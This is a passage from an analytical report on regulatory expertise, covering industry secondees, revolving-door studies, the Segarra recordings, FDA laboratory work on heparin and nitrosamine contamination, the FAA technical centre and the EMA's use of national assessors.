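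A published register of secondees would let outsiders see who came from which firm and what they worked on. Journalists could then check whether someone who advised on a rule later sold advice about it. British public bodies vary in what they disclose. The UK government's *Staff seconded from 1 January 2010 to present from listed financial institutions* (2013) gives the details one department held when asked for the employer, role, dates and cost of each Big Four secondee since 2010. The Home Office kept central records only of current secondments and said that finding the older ones would take disproportionate effort, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. In 2025 the Serious Fraud Office refused to give details of its secondees, saying they were personal data. A register would come too late to prevent a bad decision, though secondees may be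 more careful if they know their names will be on it.

Mixed teams may catch a slanted judgement earlier. If a secondee from one bank works with permanent staff and a secondee from a competitor, her colleagues may notice when her advice suits her employer. They are less likely to notice an assumption that the whole industry shares. The check also fails if she is the only person on the team who understands the subject, which may be why the regulator borrowed her. Harra's assurance that senior officials directed the tax secondees has the same weakness, since officials can direct work without being able to judge it.

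These measures also do not remove her financial interest in the firm. Many banks pay part of a bonus years later, often in shares, so she may have a stake in the bank's success while she works for its regulator. The Bank of England's *Conflicts of interest and the Prudential Regulation Committee* says that deferred pay from a regulated firm may disqualify a candidate for the committee, which oversees bank supervision in Britain, unless the pay is a small part of the candidate's wealth or someone else manages it. A regulator could apply a similar test to secondees. Her hopes of promotion would be harder to deal with, because her managers at the firm will decide on that after she returns. Studies of career records have found mixed evidence on whether such hopes make officials more lenient.

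### When the secondee goes home

A secondment closes the expertise gap only while it lasts, because much of a specialist's skill is habit and judgement that she can't write down in a handover note, such as knowing which number in a valuation report is usually wrong. If she needs two months to learn how the regulator works and spends her last month handing over, a one-year posting gives the regulator nine months of full use of her skills. The regulator must then start again with her successor.

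Firms keep the knowledge their secondees bring back. If the FCA had continued at its 2014 rate for ten years with different people each time, 250 secondees would have returned to the Big Four with a good idea of how the regulator thinks, while only 50 FCA staff would have returned from those firms. Some people in both groups would have changed jobs, but the imbalance is large enough to matter.

Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can make a regulator more dependent over time unless the regulator has a way to keep what it learns. It could pair each secondee with a permanent employee who works on the same cases, have secondees teach their colleagues to run the tests themselves, and bring in each successor before the current secondee leaves. All of this takes time away from the cases the regulator borrowed them for, so a busy regulator will be tempted to skip it. It also requires permanent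 staff who know enough to learn from secondees, and a regulator that has lost most of its specialists may not have them.

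## Do overseers with industry ties judge more leniently?

A bank examiner who hopes to work at a bank one day has a reason not to annoy it. Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, wanted to ban regulators for life from working at institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The examiner and the bank would not have to make a deal, because she can work out what banks reward from which of her colleagues they hire. A bribe does need an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, as De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*.

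The same ambition could make her stricter. If banks and law firms hire former officials for their skill, she can show hers by finding problems that others miss or winning difficult cases. She might also favour complicated rules, because firms will later pay her to explain them. Zheng's *The revolving door* calls a version of this "market expansion", in which officials increase demand for services they expect to sell after leaving government.

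The same official could write a complicated rule, punish one bank harshly to deter others, and treat another leniently.

### Who becomes a regulator, and who leaves

Future job prospects also affect who becomes a regulator. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, modelled how people of differing ability choose between banking and regulation. Some people accept lower pay to work as regulators because the job offers other benefits, such as the satisfaction of public service or training that will be useful later. In the model, bankers are more skilled on average than regulators, and their pay depends more on their performance.

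A simplified example shows what happens in a boom. Suppose a regulator pays everyone $100,000, and the job's satisfaction and training are worth another $20,000 to each employee. Banks would pay Ana $150,000, Ben $115,000 and Carl $100,000, so Ana goes to a bank while Ben and Carl choose the regulator. If a boom raises bank pay by 10%, Ben's offer rises to $126,500 and he leaves, so the regulator loses the better of its two employees.

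In Bond and Glode's model, oversight gets worse and misbehaviour at banks increases during a boom, even if every official is honest. Banning regulators from later taking bank jobs might not help, because it would remove one reason able people become regulators.

Career records fit part of this theory. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 CVs of people who had worked for a federal or state bank regulator from a professional networking site. Between 1988 and 2013, more of them left for the private sector in good economic times than in bad. The median stay was six years, and those with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than the others. About 88% of people who joined in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who joined two decades later.

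That decline seems to conflict with GAO's finding that attrition fell at the financial regulators it studied. But GAO had no data on the Federal Reserve Board, and more than half of the CVs came from people who had worked somewhere in the Federal Reserve System. People who post their CVs online may also change jobs more often than people who don't.

### Evidence against leniency

Lucca and his colleagues also used the CVs to test whether banks rewarded lenient regulators with jobs. They counted the most severe public orders that each federal regulator issued in each state and year, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice. When and where enforcement was strict, slightly more people left for the private sector and many more joined the regulators. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer should have left. Lucca and his colleagues suggest that people join a regulator to learn demanding rules, then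 use that knowledge to get jobs at banks.

This test measures how strict an agency was in a state, so it can miss one lenient examiner. If nine examiners were tough and the tenth went easy on a bank that later hired her, the figures would show her leaving a strict regulator. Trouble at banks could also raise both hiring and enforcement, because troubled banks need more people who understand regulators and receive more orders from them. Lucca and his colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve".

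*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined the careers of financial executives from 2001 to 2015. It found that a firm's share price rose by 0.6% on average, relative to its industry, on the day the firm announced it was hiring a former regulator. Investors might have expected either special treatment or better management. In the next quarter, the firm-specific part of the share price's volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm borrowed less. Firms that hired from an agency that did not regulate them saw no such change.

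This suggests that firms often hire former regulators to help them reduce risk, though a firm that has already decided to become safer may hire a regulator as part of that plan. Shive and Forster found little evidence that regulators took fewer enforcement actions or imposed smaller fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could count only public actions, and bank supervisors settle many problems confidentially, so a complaint about a risk model that an examiner quietly dropped would not appear in their data.

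The best evidence that ambition makes officials tougher comes from a study of SEC lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The researchers compared the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

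SEC lawyers who left for law firms did about as well as their colleagues on most measures. Those who left for firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been noticeably tougher. Moving from the middle to the 75th percentile of the researchers' scale of how much a firm specialized in SEC defense was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms may have wanted the most effective prosecutors, or the lawyers may have worked harder to impress them, but the SEC got tougher results in either case.

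There were some signs of leniency too. Lawyers who left the SEC for specialist firms were less likely to have had criminal proceedings accompany their cases if they were based in Washington, where they had more access to senior officials. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defence firms employed many of its former lawyers, and lawyers in their last year at the agency were less likely to charge a chief executive. Each pattern appeared in only one of the three measures.

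Officials could also do favours earlier, when they decide whether to bring a case. The SEC does not publish the investigations it drops, so deHaan and his colleagues could not check this directly. Instead, they looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and found no extra leniency in them. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted their findings. But he told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before investigations reached litigation.

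### Evidence of leniency

Patent examiners provide a much clearer test, although they do not oversee safety. They decide whether an inventor gets the right to stop others from using an invention, and many later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

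Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or roughly nine to 12 more for every 100 applications. The researchers controlled for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications, so neither explains the difference. The patent office also assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked.

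Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important. This weakens the explanation that examiners joined firms whose applications had impressed them. These examiners also granted more patents to other firms in their future employer's postal area, where they might have hoped to work. They granted more to firms near their old universities too, while examiners who stayed in government did not. The effect for future employers averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in years of weak growth.

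All these patterns are hard to explain unless examiners' hopes of future jobs played a part. An examiner may simply avoid upsetting someone she is about to ask for a job, and Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that examiners struck deals. They warn against using the results to justify a ban on such job moves. Examiners who later left seemed to grant better patents than their colleagues, except to possible employers, so a ban might drive away good people.

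*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (ProMarket, 2023), by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, describes their more recent study of the whole federal government. They used employment records covering 22 million federal employees over two decades. US law puts extra limits on what federal employees can do after leaving government if their salary passes a threshold, so someone who hopes to move to industry may prefer to stay just below it.

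Kalmenovitz and his colleagues (2025) found that officials with an incentive to protect their prospects of industry jobs started fewer enforcement actions and issued rules that cost firms less to follow, according to the summary in *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026). At agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries, they estimated that 49% of regulators responded to this incentive, giving up 7.4% of their potential pay.

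This finding is evidence against the idea that officials generally make rules burdensome to raise their own value. The study also measures whether officials want an industry job while they are still in government, which researchers in the other studies had to infer from later moves. It is less certain that wanting an industry job leads to weaker enforcement, because people who want those jobs may have favoured lighter regulation anyway.

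A regulator's move to industry does not by itself show that they judged leniently. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on approvals of drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of them later worked or consulted for drug companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* presents this as a source of bias. Such moves certainly create an opportunity for bias, but Bien and Prasad did not compare the 15 reviewers' decisions with those of their colleagues.

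### Why the findings differ

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable depends on the agency. Much of the difference between agencies comes from the details of each job.

| Official | Likely employer known in advance? | Who decides? | Who sees toughness? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Yes, the law firm's name is on the file | Mostly one person | The law firm it hurts | More lenient to future employers |
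| SEC trial lawyer | Only roughly | A small team, under senior officials | Anyone who reads the court records | Tougher, if later hired by a specialist firm |
| Bank examiner | Often, since it may be the bank itself | A team, under senior officials | Mainly the bank | Little sign of leniency, but the tests are weak |

A patent examiner can please a particular law firm by granting its applications, and the firm can see who granted them because the examiner's name is on the cover sheet of the decision. An SEC lawyer has no such easy way to please a future employer. None of the lawyers in deHaan's sample joined a firm they had faced in one of these cases, and a defence firm has little reason to mind that a new recruit was hard on a rival's client.

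How much one person can decide also matters. A supervisor has to approve a junior patent examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp". FDA drug reviewers work in teams, and a colleague may object if one of them ignores a problem. Teamwork makes favours harder to do, but also harder to detect, because researchers usually can't tell who softened a joint decision. Finding no favouritism at an agency that works in teams is therefore only mildly reassuring.

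Officials gain more from toughness if outsiders can see it. An SEC lawyer who wins large damages has a public record to show employers. A bank examiner who makes a bank fix a bad model may have only a confidential report, and the people most likely to remember it work at the bank. Credit-rating analysts, whose ratings are public, fall in between. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that these analysts gave only modestly higher ratings to companies they later joined, and that one group of analysts who moved was more accurate overall.

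These explanations came after the results, and there are too few studies to test each one separately. Still, they suggest that we can learn little about bank supervision from the SEC findings. A bank examiner may know exactly which bank could hire her, and she has few chances to build a public reputation for toughness.

### Officials who come from industry

Most of these studies concern people who left government permanently, so they are only indirect evidence about secondments. They still give cause for concern, because a secondee already knows her next employer, which will decide on her promotion. If she steps aside from her own firm's cases, she cannot help it directly, but she could still favour its clients or the industry as a whole. Patent examiners were similarly generous to firms that never hired them.

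Studies of people who arrive from industry are more relevant to this question. deHaan and his colleagues knew the SEC lawyer's earlier job in 195 of their observations, each covering one lawyer's work on one case. In 141 of these, the lawyer had come from a private law firm. These lawyers were neither softer nor tougher than the others. The sample was small, though, and SEC lawyers don't usually judge their old firm's own work.

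SEC accountants sometimes judge more leniently when they have industry ties. They review companies' financial statements, which an outside accounting firm has already audited. Toynbee, Matthew Kubic and another colleague found that an SEC accountant who used to work for one of the big accounting firms, such as Deloitte, was less likely to find an error if that firm was the auditor (Toynbee, *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*).

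The reviewers had no financial stake in the result and no continuing relationship with the auditor. They may have trusted methods they had learned while working there, or found it hard to believe that former colleagues had made a mistake. Either would make an accounting error easy to miss. The bias faded over several years at the SEC. Someone on a two-year posting might leave before that happened, and the job waiting for her would be an added incentive to be lenient.

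Leaders' backgrounds may also matter. Charles-Cadogan cites research by Stefano Colonnello and colleagues on European bank supervision before the ECB took over in 2014. They found that banks held less regulatory capital and grew faster when former financial executives sat on their supervisors' boards. Banks' shares also tended to do well in connection with such appointments. That looks like leniency, but governments that wanted banks to grow may have been more likely to appoint bankers.

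### Deference without a job offer

The SEC accountants' blind spot resembles cultural capture, in which officials sincerely come to share the industry's outlook. Kwak used the idea to help explain why regulators were so receptive to the financial industry's view of markets before the 2008 crisis. An official who cannot judge a technical argument on its merits may rely on who is making it, and a confident banker with an impressive career will often seem the safest person to trust. A wider expertise gap therefore makes cultural capture more likely.

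A ban on later jobs would do little about this and might also miss the most influential people. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and worry more about capture at the top of the agency. A senior official's assumptions can affect hundreds of cases even if she does no one a favour.

Evidence of cultural capture in bank supervision comes mainly from interviews and individual cases. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how the bank had supervised Wall Street before the crisis. Some of the New York Fed staff interviewed by Beim and his team thought supervisors had been too deferential to banks and slow to press them about problems, and one said that capture had set in within three weeks.

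Staff also described a workplace where people looked for consensus, feared mistakes and waited to hear what their bosses thought. That can protect a bank even if none of its supervisors like bankers, because objecting is usually riskier than staying quiet. Beim urged the New York Fed to hire independent thinkers and encourage them to disagree. Hindsight may have sharpened his interviewees' criticisms, since they were looking back on a disaster, but they were describing their own employer.

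In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, to help examine Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in September 2014.

One set of recordings concerned a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander appear better capitalized. The New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman, Michael Silva, thought the deal was legal but "shady". His team asked Goldman about it, but politely. Afterwards, one colleague worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. Supervisors who rely on a bank for information have a practical reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they don't want a job there or admire bankers.

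Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. In another recording, Silva pressed her to change that conclusion. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her about a week later, in May 2012, after seven months in the job.

The New York Fed said it had dismissed her solely because of her performance, and it rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. Segarra sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, largely because the law protecting bank whistleblowers did not cover complaints about breaches of mere guidance. An appeals court agreed the next year. Neither court decided whether she had been right about Goldman.

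The recordings are good evidence of how some supervisors talked and how cautiously they treated a powerful bank, but weaker evidence that they reached the wrong decisions. Silva and Segarra disagreed partly about whether a collection of separate policies could count as a firm-wide policy, and a supervisor can overrule an examiner for good reasons. The published recordings are also selective, because Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to publish.

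Dudley defended his staff before a Senate committee in November 2014 and described changes the New York Fed had made since the crisis. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington had just announced a review of whether officials making decisions about the largest banks were hearing dissenting views from examiners.

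## What do in-house laboratories give the FDA?

Officials who can test a product themselves depend less on what its maker tells them. The FDA runs several laboratories where its scientists can check what is in a pill or measure how a new scanner performs. Much of their work is research, though, and most of it is not about a specific product under review.

### The main laboratories

The sizes in the table come from the FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* and *CBER’s Research Scientists*, and from *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), a review by the FDA Science Board, the agency's outside scientific advisers. The 2007 figures may be well out of date.

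| Laboratories | Main work | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR), Arkansas | Research on how chemicals harm the body | 199 full-time equivalents and $71.8 million (2026) |
| Biologics centre (CBER) | Research on vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies | About 450 research scientists |
| Device centre's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories (OSEL) | Testing devices and developing test methods | 205 laboratory staff at the device centre (2007) |
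| Drug centre's own laboratories, including one in St. Louis | Testing medicines and developing test methods | 54 scientists, 19 fellows and 11 visiting scientists (2007) |
| Field laboratories for drugs | Testing samples that inspectors collect | 53 full-time equivalents and $32.2 million (2026) |

The National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR) opened in 1971 and has a campus of a million square feet, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. It does not approve products, but most of the biologics centre's research scientists help decide on them as "researcher-reviewers", who divide their time between experiments and companies' applications. OSEL runs about 150 research projects, according to the FDA's *Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories*. Howard Sklamberg, a former FDA deputy commissioner, told RAPS that the St. Louis laboratory does most of the drug centre's testing.

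### Tests, methods and skills

The FDA sometimes needs to test products whose makers would never send it data. In 2019, more than 2,000 Americans suffered lung injuries after vaping. Investigators sent liquids that patients had used, many of them bought from illegal dealers, to the FDA's Forensic Chemistry Center in Cincinnati. Its chemists found vitamin E acetate, an oily thickener, in many of the liquids that contained THC, the main drug in cannabis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then found the same chemical in fluid from patients' lungs.

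FDA scientists also develop test methods for companies to use. OSEL has a catalogue of more than 100 tools, such as objects that imitate body tissue in a scanner, according to the FDA's *Science & Engineering Laboratories*. Companies can use these tools instead of inventing their own tests, but they don't have to. Other methods are harder to avoid. According to the FDA Science Board, the FDA's laboratory work on machines that break up urinary tract stones with shock waves led to guidance on testing the machines, and eventually to two international standards. A drug test becomes compulsory when it enters the US Pharmacopeia, a book of quality standards that federal law recognizes.

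Research also keeps reviewers in practice. According to the FDA, its biologics centre has used researcher-reviewers for more than 75 years. They judge how a company makes its product and checks its quality, which is especially difficult for vaccines and gene therapies because these come from living cells, and small changes in how the cells are grown can change the product. A reviewer who grows cells in her own laboratory knows how often batches go wrong, and may be suspicious of a company that reports no failures. Collins and Evans would call her knowledge contributory expertise.

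Research can also prepare an agency for a problem before it arrives. The Science Board reported that FDA scientists were working on tests for West Nile virus before others suspected that blood could transmit it. Investigators confirmed in 2002 that patients had caught the virus from transfusions, and by the following summer blood banks were screening donations nationwide.

Laboratories also help the FDA recruit, because many good scientists want to keep doing and publishing research. The Science Board thought the agency could attract them with its reputation and interesting work, but would have "no hope to compete" on salary alone. In 2003, the FDA moved responsibility for many biological drugs from its biologics centre to its drug centre, which had far fewer laboratory scientists. Before the move, a former division director warned that less emphasis on research could lengthen reviews, according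 to Pink Sheet's *CBER/CDER Reorganization Will Lengthen Reviews, Ex-FDAer Warns HHS*.

### Contaminated heparin

Hospitals use heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, in surgery and dialysis. In November 2007, children on dialysis at a St. Louis hospital began having sudden reactions, with swelling and falling blood pressure. Public health officials traced the reactions to heparin sold by Baxter, which began recalling batches in January 2008. The raw heparin came from a plant in China that the FDA had never inspected, because officials had confused it with a plant that had a similar name.

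The contaminated heparin had passed the required tests because the contaminant also slowed clotting. The tests measured how well a sample did this, on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker, according to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*.

FDA chemists compared suspect batches with normal ones using two techniques that gave more detail. Capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how fast they move in an electric field. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows which chemical groups a sample contains. Both detected a foreign substance in the suspect batches. On March 5 the FDA announced that a heparin-like contaminant made up 5% to 20% of the suspect samples. It soon published both methods so that manufacturers and other governments could check their own stocks.

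The FDA relied on university and company partners to help identify the contaminant. Marco Guerrini and other specialists at the Ronzoni Institute in Milan determined its structure with colleagues from MIT, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the FDA and Momenta, a Massachusetts drug company. It was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap substance from animal cartilage. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* reports that scientists concluded the contamination was deliberate because the compound does not exist in nature. A later study, *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, found that someone had added such contaminants in the first stages of production.

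Momenta's scientists and their partners also worked out how the contaminant hurt patients. It set off a chain of reactions in the blood that produces bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. Pigs given the contaminant had the same drop in pressure.

Estimates of the deaths differ. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81, along with 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 in North America alone. Most people who got contaminated heparin had no reported reaction, which helps explain why doctors didn't notice sooner. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* cites only hundreds of reports from what were probably millions of contaminated doses.

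The FDA's chemists could see that something was wrong and turn a research technique into a routine check. They relied on outside partners for the rarer skill of working out the structure of complex sugars, but they could follow the partners' work because they used the same instruments. One partner, Momenta, was seeking FDA approval for a generic version of a drug made from heparin, and a competitor later complained that the collaboration had given Momenta an unfair advantage.

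From June 2008, the US Pharmacopeia required manufacturers to test heparin with both techniques. NMR was already a standard tool in chemistry, and scientists at a Brazilian hospital used it to quickly find the contaminant in their own supplies. The FDA or the manufacturers could have done the same before anyone died if they had thought to look.

### Nitrosamines in valsartan

Industry, not the FDA's chemists, discovered the problem with valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug. In June 2018 a customer of Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient, complained about an unexplained peak in its test results. The peak turned out to be NDMA, a probable human carcinogen from a family of chemicals called nitrosamines. Huahai told regulators, and recalls began in July.

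Years earlier, Huahai had changed how it made the drug. The new process used a solvent that can break down into dimethylamine, then added a nitrite, which turns dimethylamine into NDMA. Regulators had not foreseen this reaction, and ordinary purity tests could easily miss the small amounts of NDMA it produced. In 2017 an FDA inspector criticized how the plant handled odd test results, but nobody identified the NDMA until the customer complained.

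FDA chemists then developed a method to measure NDMA, and the agency published it in August 2018. They warmed a sample in a sealed vial, drew off the vapour and used a mass spectrometer to identify NDMA by the mass of its molecules and fragments. In October the FDA published a version that also detected a second nitrosamine.

These methods let the FDA test valsartan from across the US market and publish each company's results. The worst tablets contained about 20 micrograms of NDMA, roughly 200 times the daily amount the agency considers acceptable, while others had no detectable NDMA. Patients could therefore switch to a safer brand instead of giving up a drug they needed. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, one extra person would get cancer.

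Other regulators and manufacturers could now run the same test and compare results. Recalls spread to the related drugs losartan and irbesartan. Since 2020 the FDA has told companies to assess all their medicines for nitrosamines and test any that are at risk. Companies may use their own methods if they can show these work, so the FDA's methods serve mainly as a benchmark.

A method that the FDA had published for testing valsartan also gave misleading results when it was used on another drug. In September 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy with its own laboratory, reported that it had used the method on ranitidine, a heartburn drug, and found nearly 3,000 micrograms of NDMA per tablet. The FDA's chemists realized that the method heated the sample enough to create NDMA from the ranitidine itself. They switched to a method that did not heat the sample and found at most about 0.9 micrograms per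 tablet.

That was still about nine times the acceptable daily amount. Further tests showed that NDMA built up in ranitidine during storage, especially in warm places, and in April 2020 the FDA asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine from the market. Valisure had been right that ranitidine was unsafe but had overstated the amount of NDMA by a factor of roughly 3,000, and an agency without chemists would have had trouble telling which part to believe.

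### Doubts about relevance and cost

In 2007 the FDA Science Board concluded, in a review requested by the commissioner, that the agency could not fulfil its mission because its scientific base had eroded. Its methods for evaluating products had hardly changed in 50 years, while drug companies had adopted methods based on genes and molecules. Over two decades Congress had passed 123 laws that added to the FDA's work, but had funded only 646 more employees, a rise of 9%.

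The Board said that some of the drug and device reviews supported by user fees might be an exception. The fees had strengthened the review of applications but had done little for the laboratories. NCTR and the field laboratories for drugs still depend entirely on money from Congress.

The Board also had doubts about NCTR. Other agencies funded and directed much of its research, and the Board wanted a rigorous review of how NCTR could better serve the FDA. The FDA's figures for 2006 link 117 NCTR publications to the drug centre's work but only three to the biologics centre's and two to the device centre's. Those two centres had large laboratories of their own, so they may have needed less help, but the pattern is odd for a laboratory meant to serve the whole agency.

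The FDA Science Board was much more positive in *Mission Possible* (2015). It called the agency's response "extensive, transformative, and laudable", citing a new office to coordinate science and a central campus with modern laboratories. But it found that much of the FDA's toxicology still relied on decades-old principles.

Both reviews came from panels of experts from universities, industry and public bodies, who could be expected to value research. The 2007 panel asked too much in wanting the FDA's scientists to know at least as much as the companies whose products they judge. In the heparin and valsartan cases, FDA chemists did useful work without being the world's leading experts on either drug. The panel was more realistic about new fields of science, for which it recommended a central group of at least 20 research scientists who would work with outside laboratories, since the FDA could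 not afford to cover every field itself.

An agency needs more staff if its reviewers also do research. The FDA says its researcher-reviewers spend up to about half their time on review. If all 450 of the biologics centre's research scientists spent half their time on it, they would do the work of 225 full-time reviewers. They may also choose research questions that help them publish but are of little use in review. The centre tries to prevent this by having outside scientists visit the laboratories and assess each programme, and the FDA says managers use these assessments when allocating resources.

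The FDA argues that doing research maintains the expertise reviewers need. This is plausible, particularly for gene therapies and other products that few people know how to make, but less so for products that change slowly. The evidence is mainly examples like West Nile virus, which do not show that reviewers who also do research make better decisions than full-time reviewers who attend conferences and consult outside experts.

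### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In early March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced that it was ending the lease on the St. Louis laboratory. Officials reversed the decision within days, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *St. Louis FDA lab dodges federal DOGE threat, will remain open* (2025). RAPS reported that the lease was one of 30 at the FDA that the team had listed for cancellation, with claimed savings totaling at least $29.6 million. In its 2027 budget request, the FDA asked for $46.4 million to keep buildings it had planned to give up in 2026, though these may not be the buildings on the team's list.

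The layoffs that April did more damage. About 75 people at NCTR, roughly a quarter of its staff, lost their jobs or resigned, according to Arkansas Business' *Federal Layoffs Hit Arkansas FDA Lab, Leaving Research In Limbo*. An unnamed source told RAPS that the layoffs had "decimated" the FDA's San Francisco laboratory and complained that the agency was keeping inspectors but not the people who test their samples.

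FDA commissioner Martin Makary said that the layoffs had not cut any scientific reviewers or inspectors, according to RAPS. Even if that is right, sparing those two groups does not protect the chemists who test heparin, who are usually in neither. The biologics centre's researcher-reviewers were safer from the layoffs, but not from the wider loss of staff. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* reports that staffing fell by 14% at the biologics centre and 13% at the drug centre between the end of June and the end of September 2025. These figures cover everyone at the two centres, and they look much worse than the FDA's figures for drug review, which count paid hours over the whole year.

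The laboratories' budgets have also shrunk. Between 2025 and 2026, NCTR's budget fell from $77.7 million to $71.8 million, and the drug field laboratories' budget fell from $36.9 million to $32.2 million. The much smaller device field laboratories got slightly more.

For 2027 the administration proposed moving NCTR from the FDA to a new National Center for Chemicals and Toxins at the CDC, along with four other federal research bodies, according to the budget summary from HHS, the department that runs both agencies. The move might reduce duplication, and the Science Board had already noticed how much of NCTR's work other agencies directed. But the FDA would have to compete with the rest of the department for the toxicologists' time, and could no longer order them to drop a project in an emergency.

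The effect on safety is much harder to measure than the number of people who left. A contaminated batch that nobody tests shows up in the FDA's statistics only if doctors notice patients getting sick. Cancer from a nitrosamine could take decades to appear, and even then a doctor could not trace one patient's tumour to a pill.

### The FAA's technical centre

The FAA does much of its research and testing at the William J. Hughes Technical Center, near Atlantic City, New Jersey. Staff there test air traffic control systems and set fire to aircraft cabins to learn how flames and smoke spread.

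The centre's best-known success followed the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, when vapour in a fuel tank exploded and killed 230 people. Filling the empty part of a tank with nitrogen prevents such explosions, but an advisory committee with many industry members concluded in 2001 that the equipment would cost too much. FAA engineers then built a simpler, lighter system that filters most of the oxygen out of air from the engines and showed in flight tests that it worked. In 2008 the FAA required manufacturers and airlines to make the tanks of many large airliners less likely to explode.

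The FAA's engineers, like the FDA's chemists with ranitidine, could test a claim that the agency would otherwise have had to argue about on paper. But the FAA separates research from approval more than the biologics centre does. The engineers who certify new aircraft mostly work in other offices and do not spend half their week at the Technical Center, so its research does less to keep their skills up to date.

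## How does the European Medicines Agency draw on national assessors?

When a company applies for an EU-wide licence for a medicine, most of the scientists who study its data work for national agencies, such as Sweden's or Portugal's. The EMA brings them together, pays their agencies, manages the timetable and runs the committees that decide what to recommend.

European countries had their own medicines regulators before the EU created the EMA in 1995. These agencies still need assessors because they license many medicines for their home markets, including most generics. A large central staff would have duplicated those assessors or drawn them away. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), the network includes around 50 authorities and more than 5,000 experts. The second figure counts people the EMA can call on, not full-time jobs. The EMA itself has about 770 full-time-equivalent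 staff, of whom 92 work on applications for new human medicines. The FDA reviews drugs with its own teams, which have more than 5,000 people.

### One application, 210 days

Suppose a company has a new cancer drug. EU law requires it to apply to the EMA instead of to each country separately.

The application goes to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP). The 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway each nominate one member, and five extra members cover fields such as biostatistics, as EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) show. The committee appoints one member as rapporteur and another as co-rapporteur, for example its Swedish and Portuguese members, and each leads a team of assessors. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the choice depends on who has the best expertise for that product.

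Under the process described in EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the Swedish and Portuguese teams then assess the same evidence separately, and each writes its own report. Meanwhile, two members of EMA's drug-safety committee assess the company's plan for managing risks once the drug is on sale. The rapporteurs can also request an inspection of the factory or a trial site.

The two reports then go to all members of both committees. Peer reviewers from the CHMP check whether each team's reasoning is sound. After a meeting to discuss everyone's comments, the two reports are combined into one, which the CHMP adopts by day 120 with a list of questions for the company.

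The clock then stops while the company prepares its answers, generally for up to three months. Once it restarts, the Swedish and Portuguese teams assess the answers. By day 180 the committee usually has a second list of questions, and the company gets about another month to answer them. If major objections remain, the company may have to explain itself to the committee in person. The committee can also consult outside specialists, doctors and patients.

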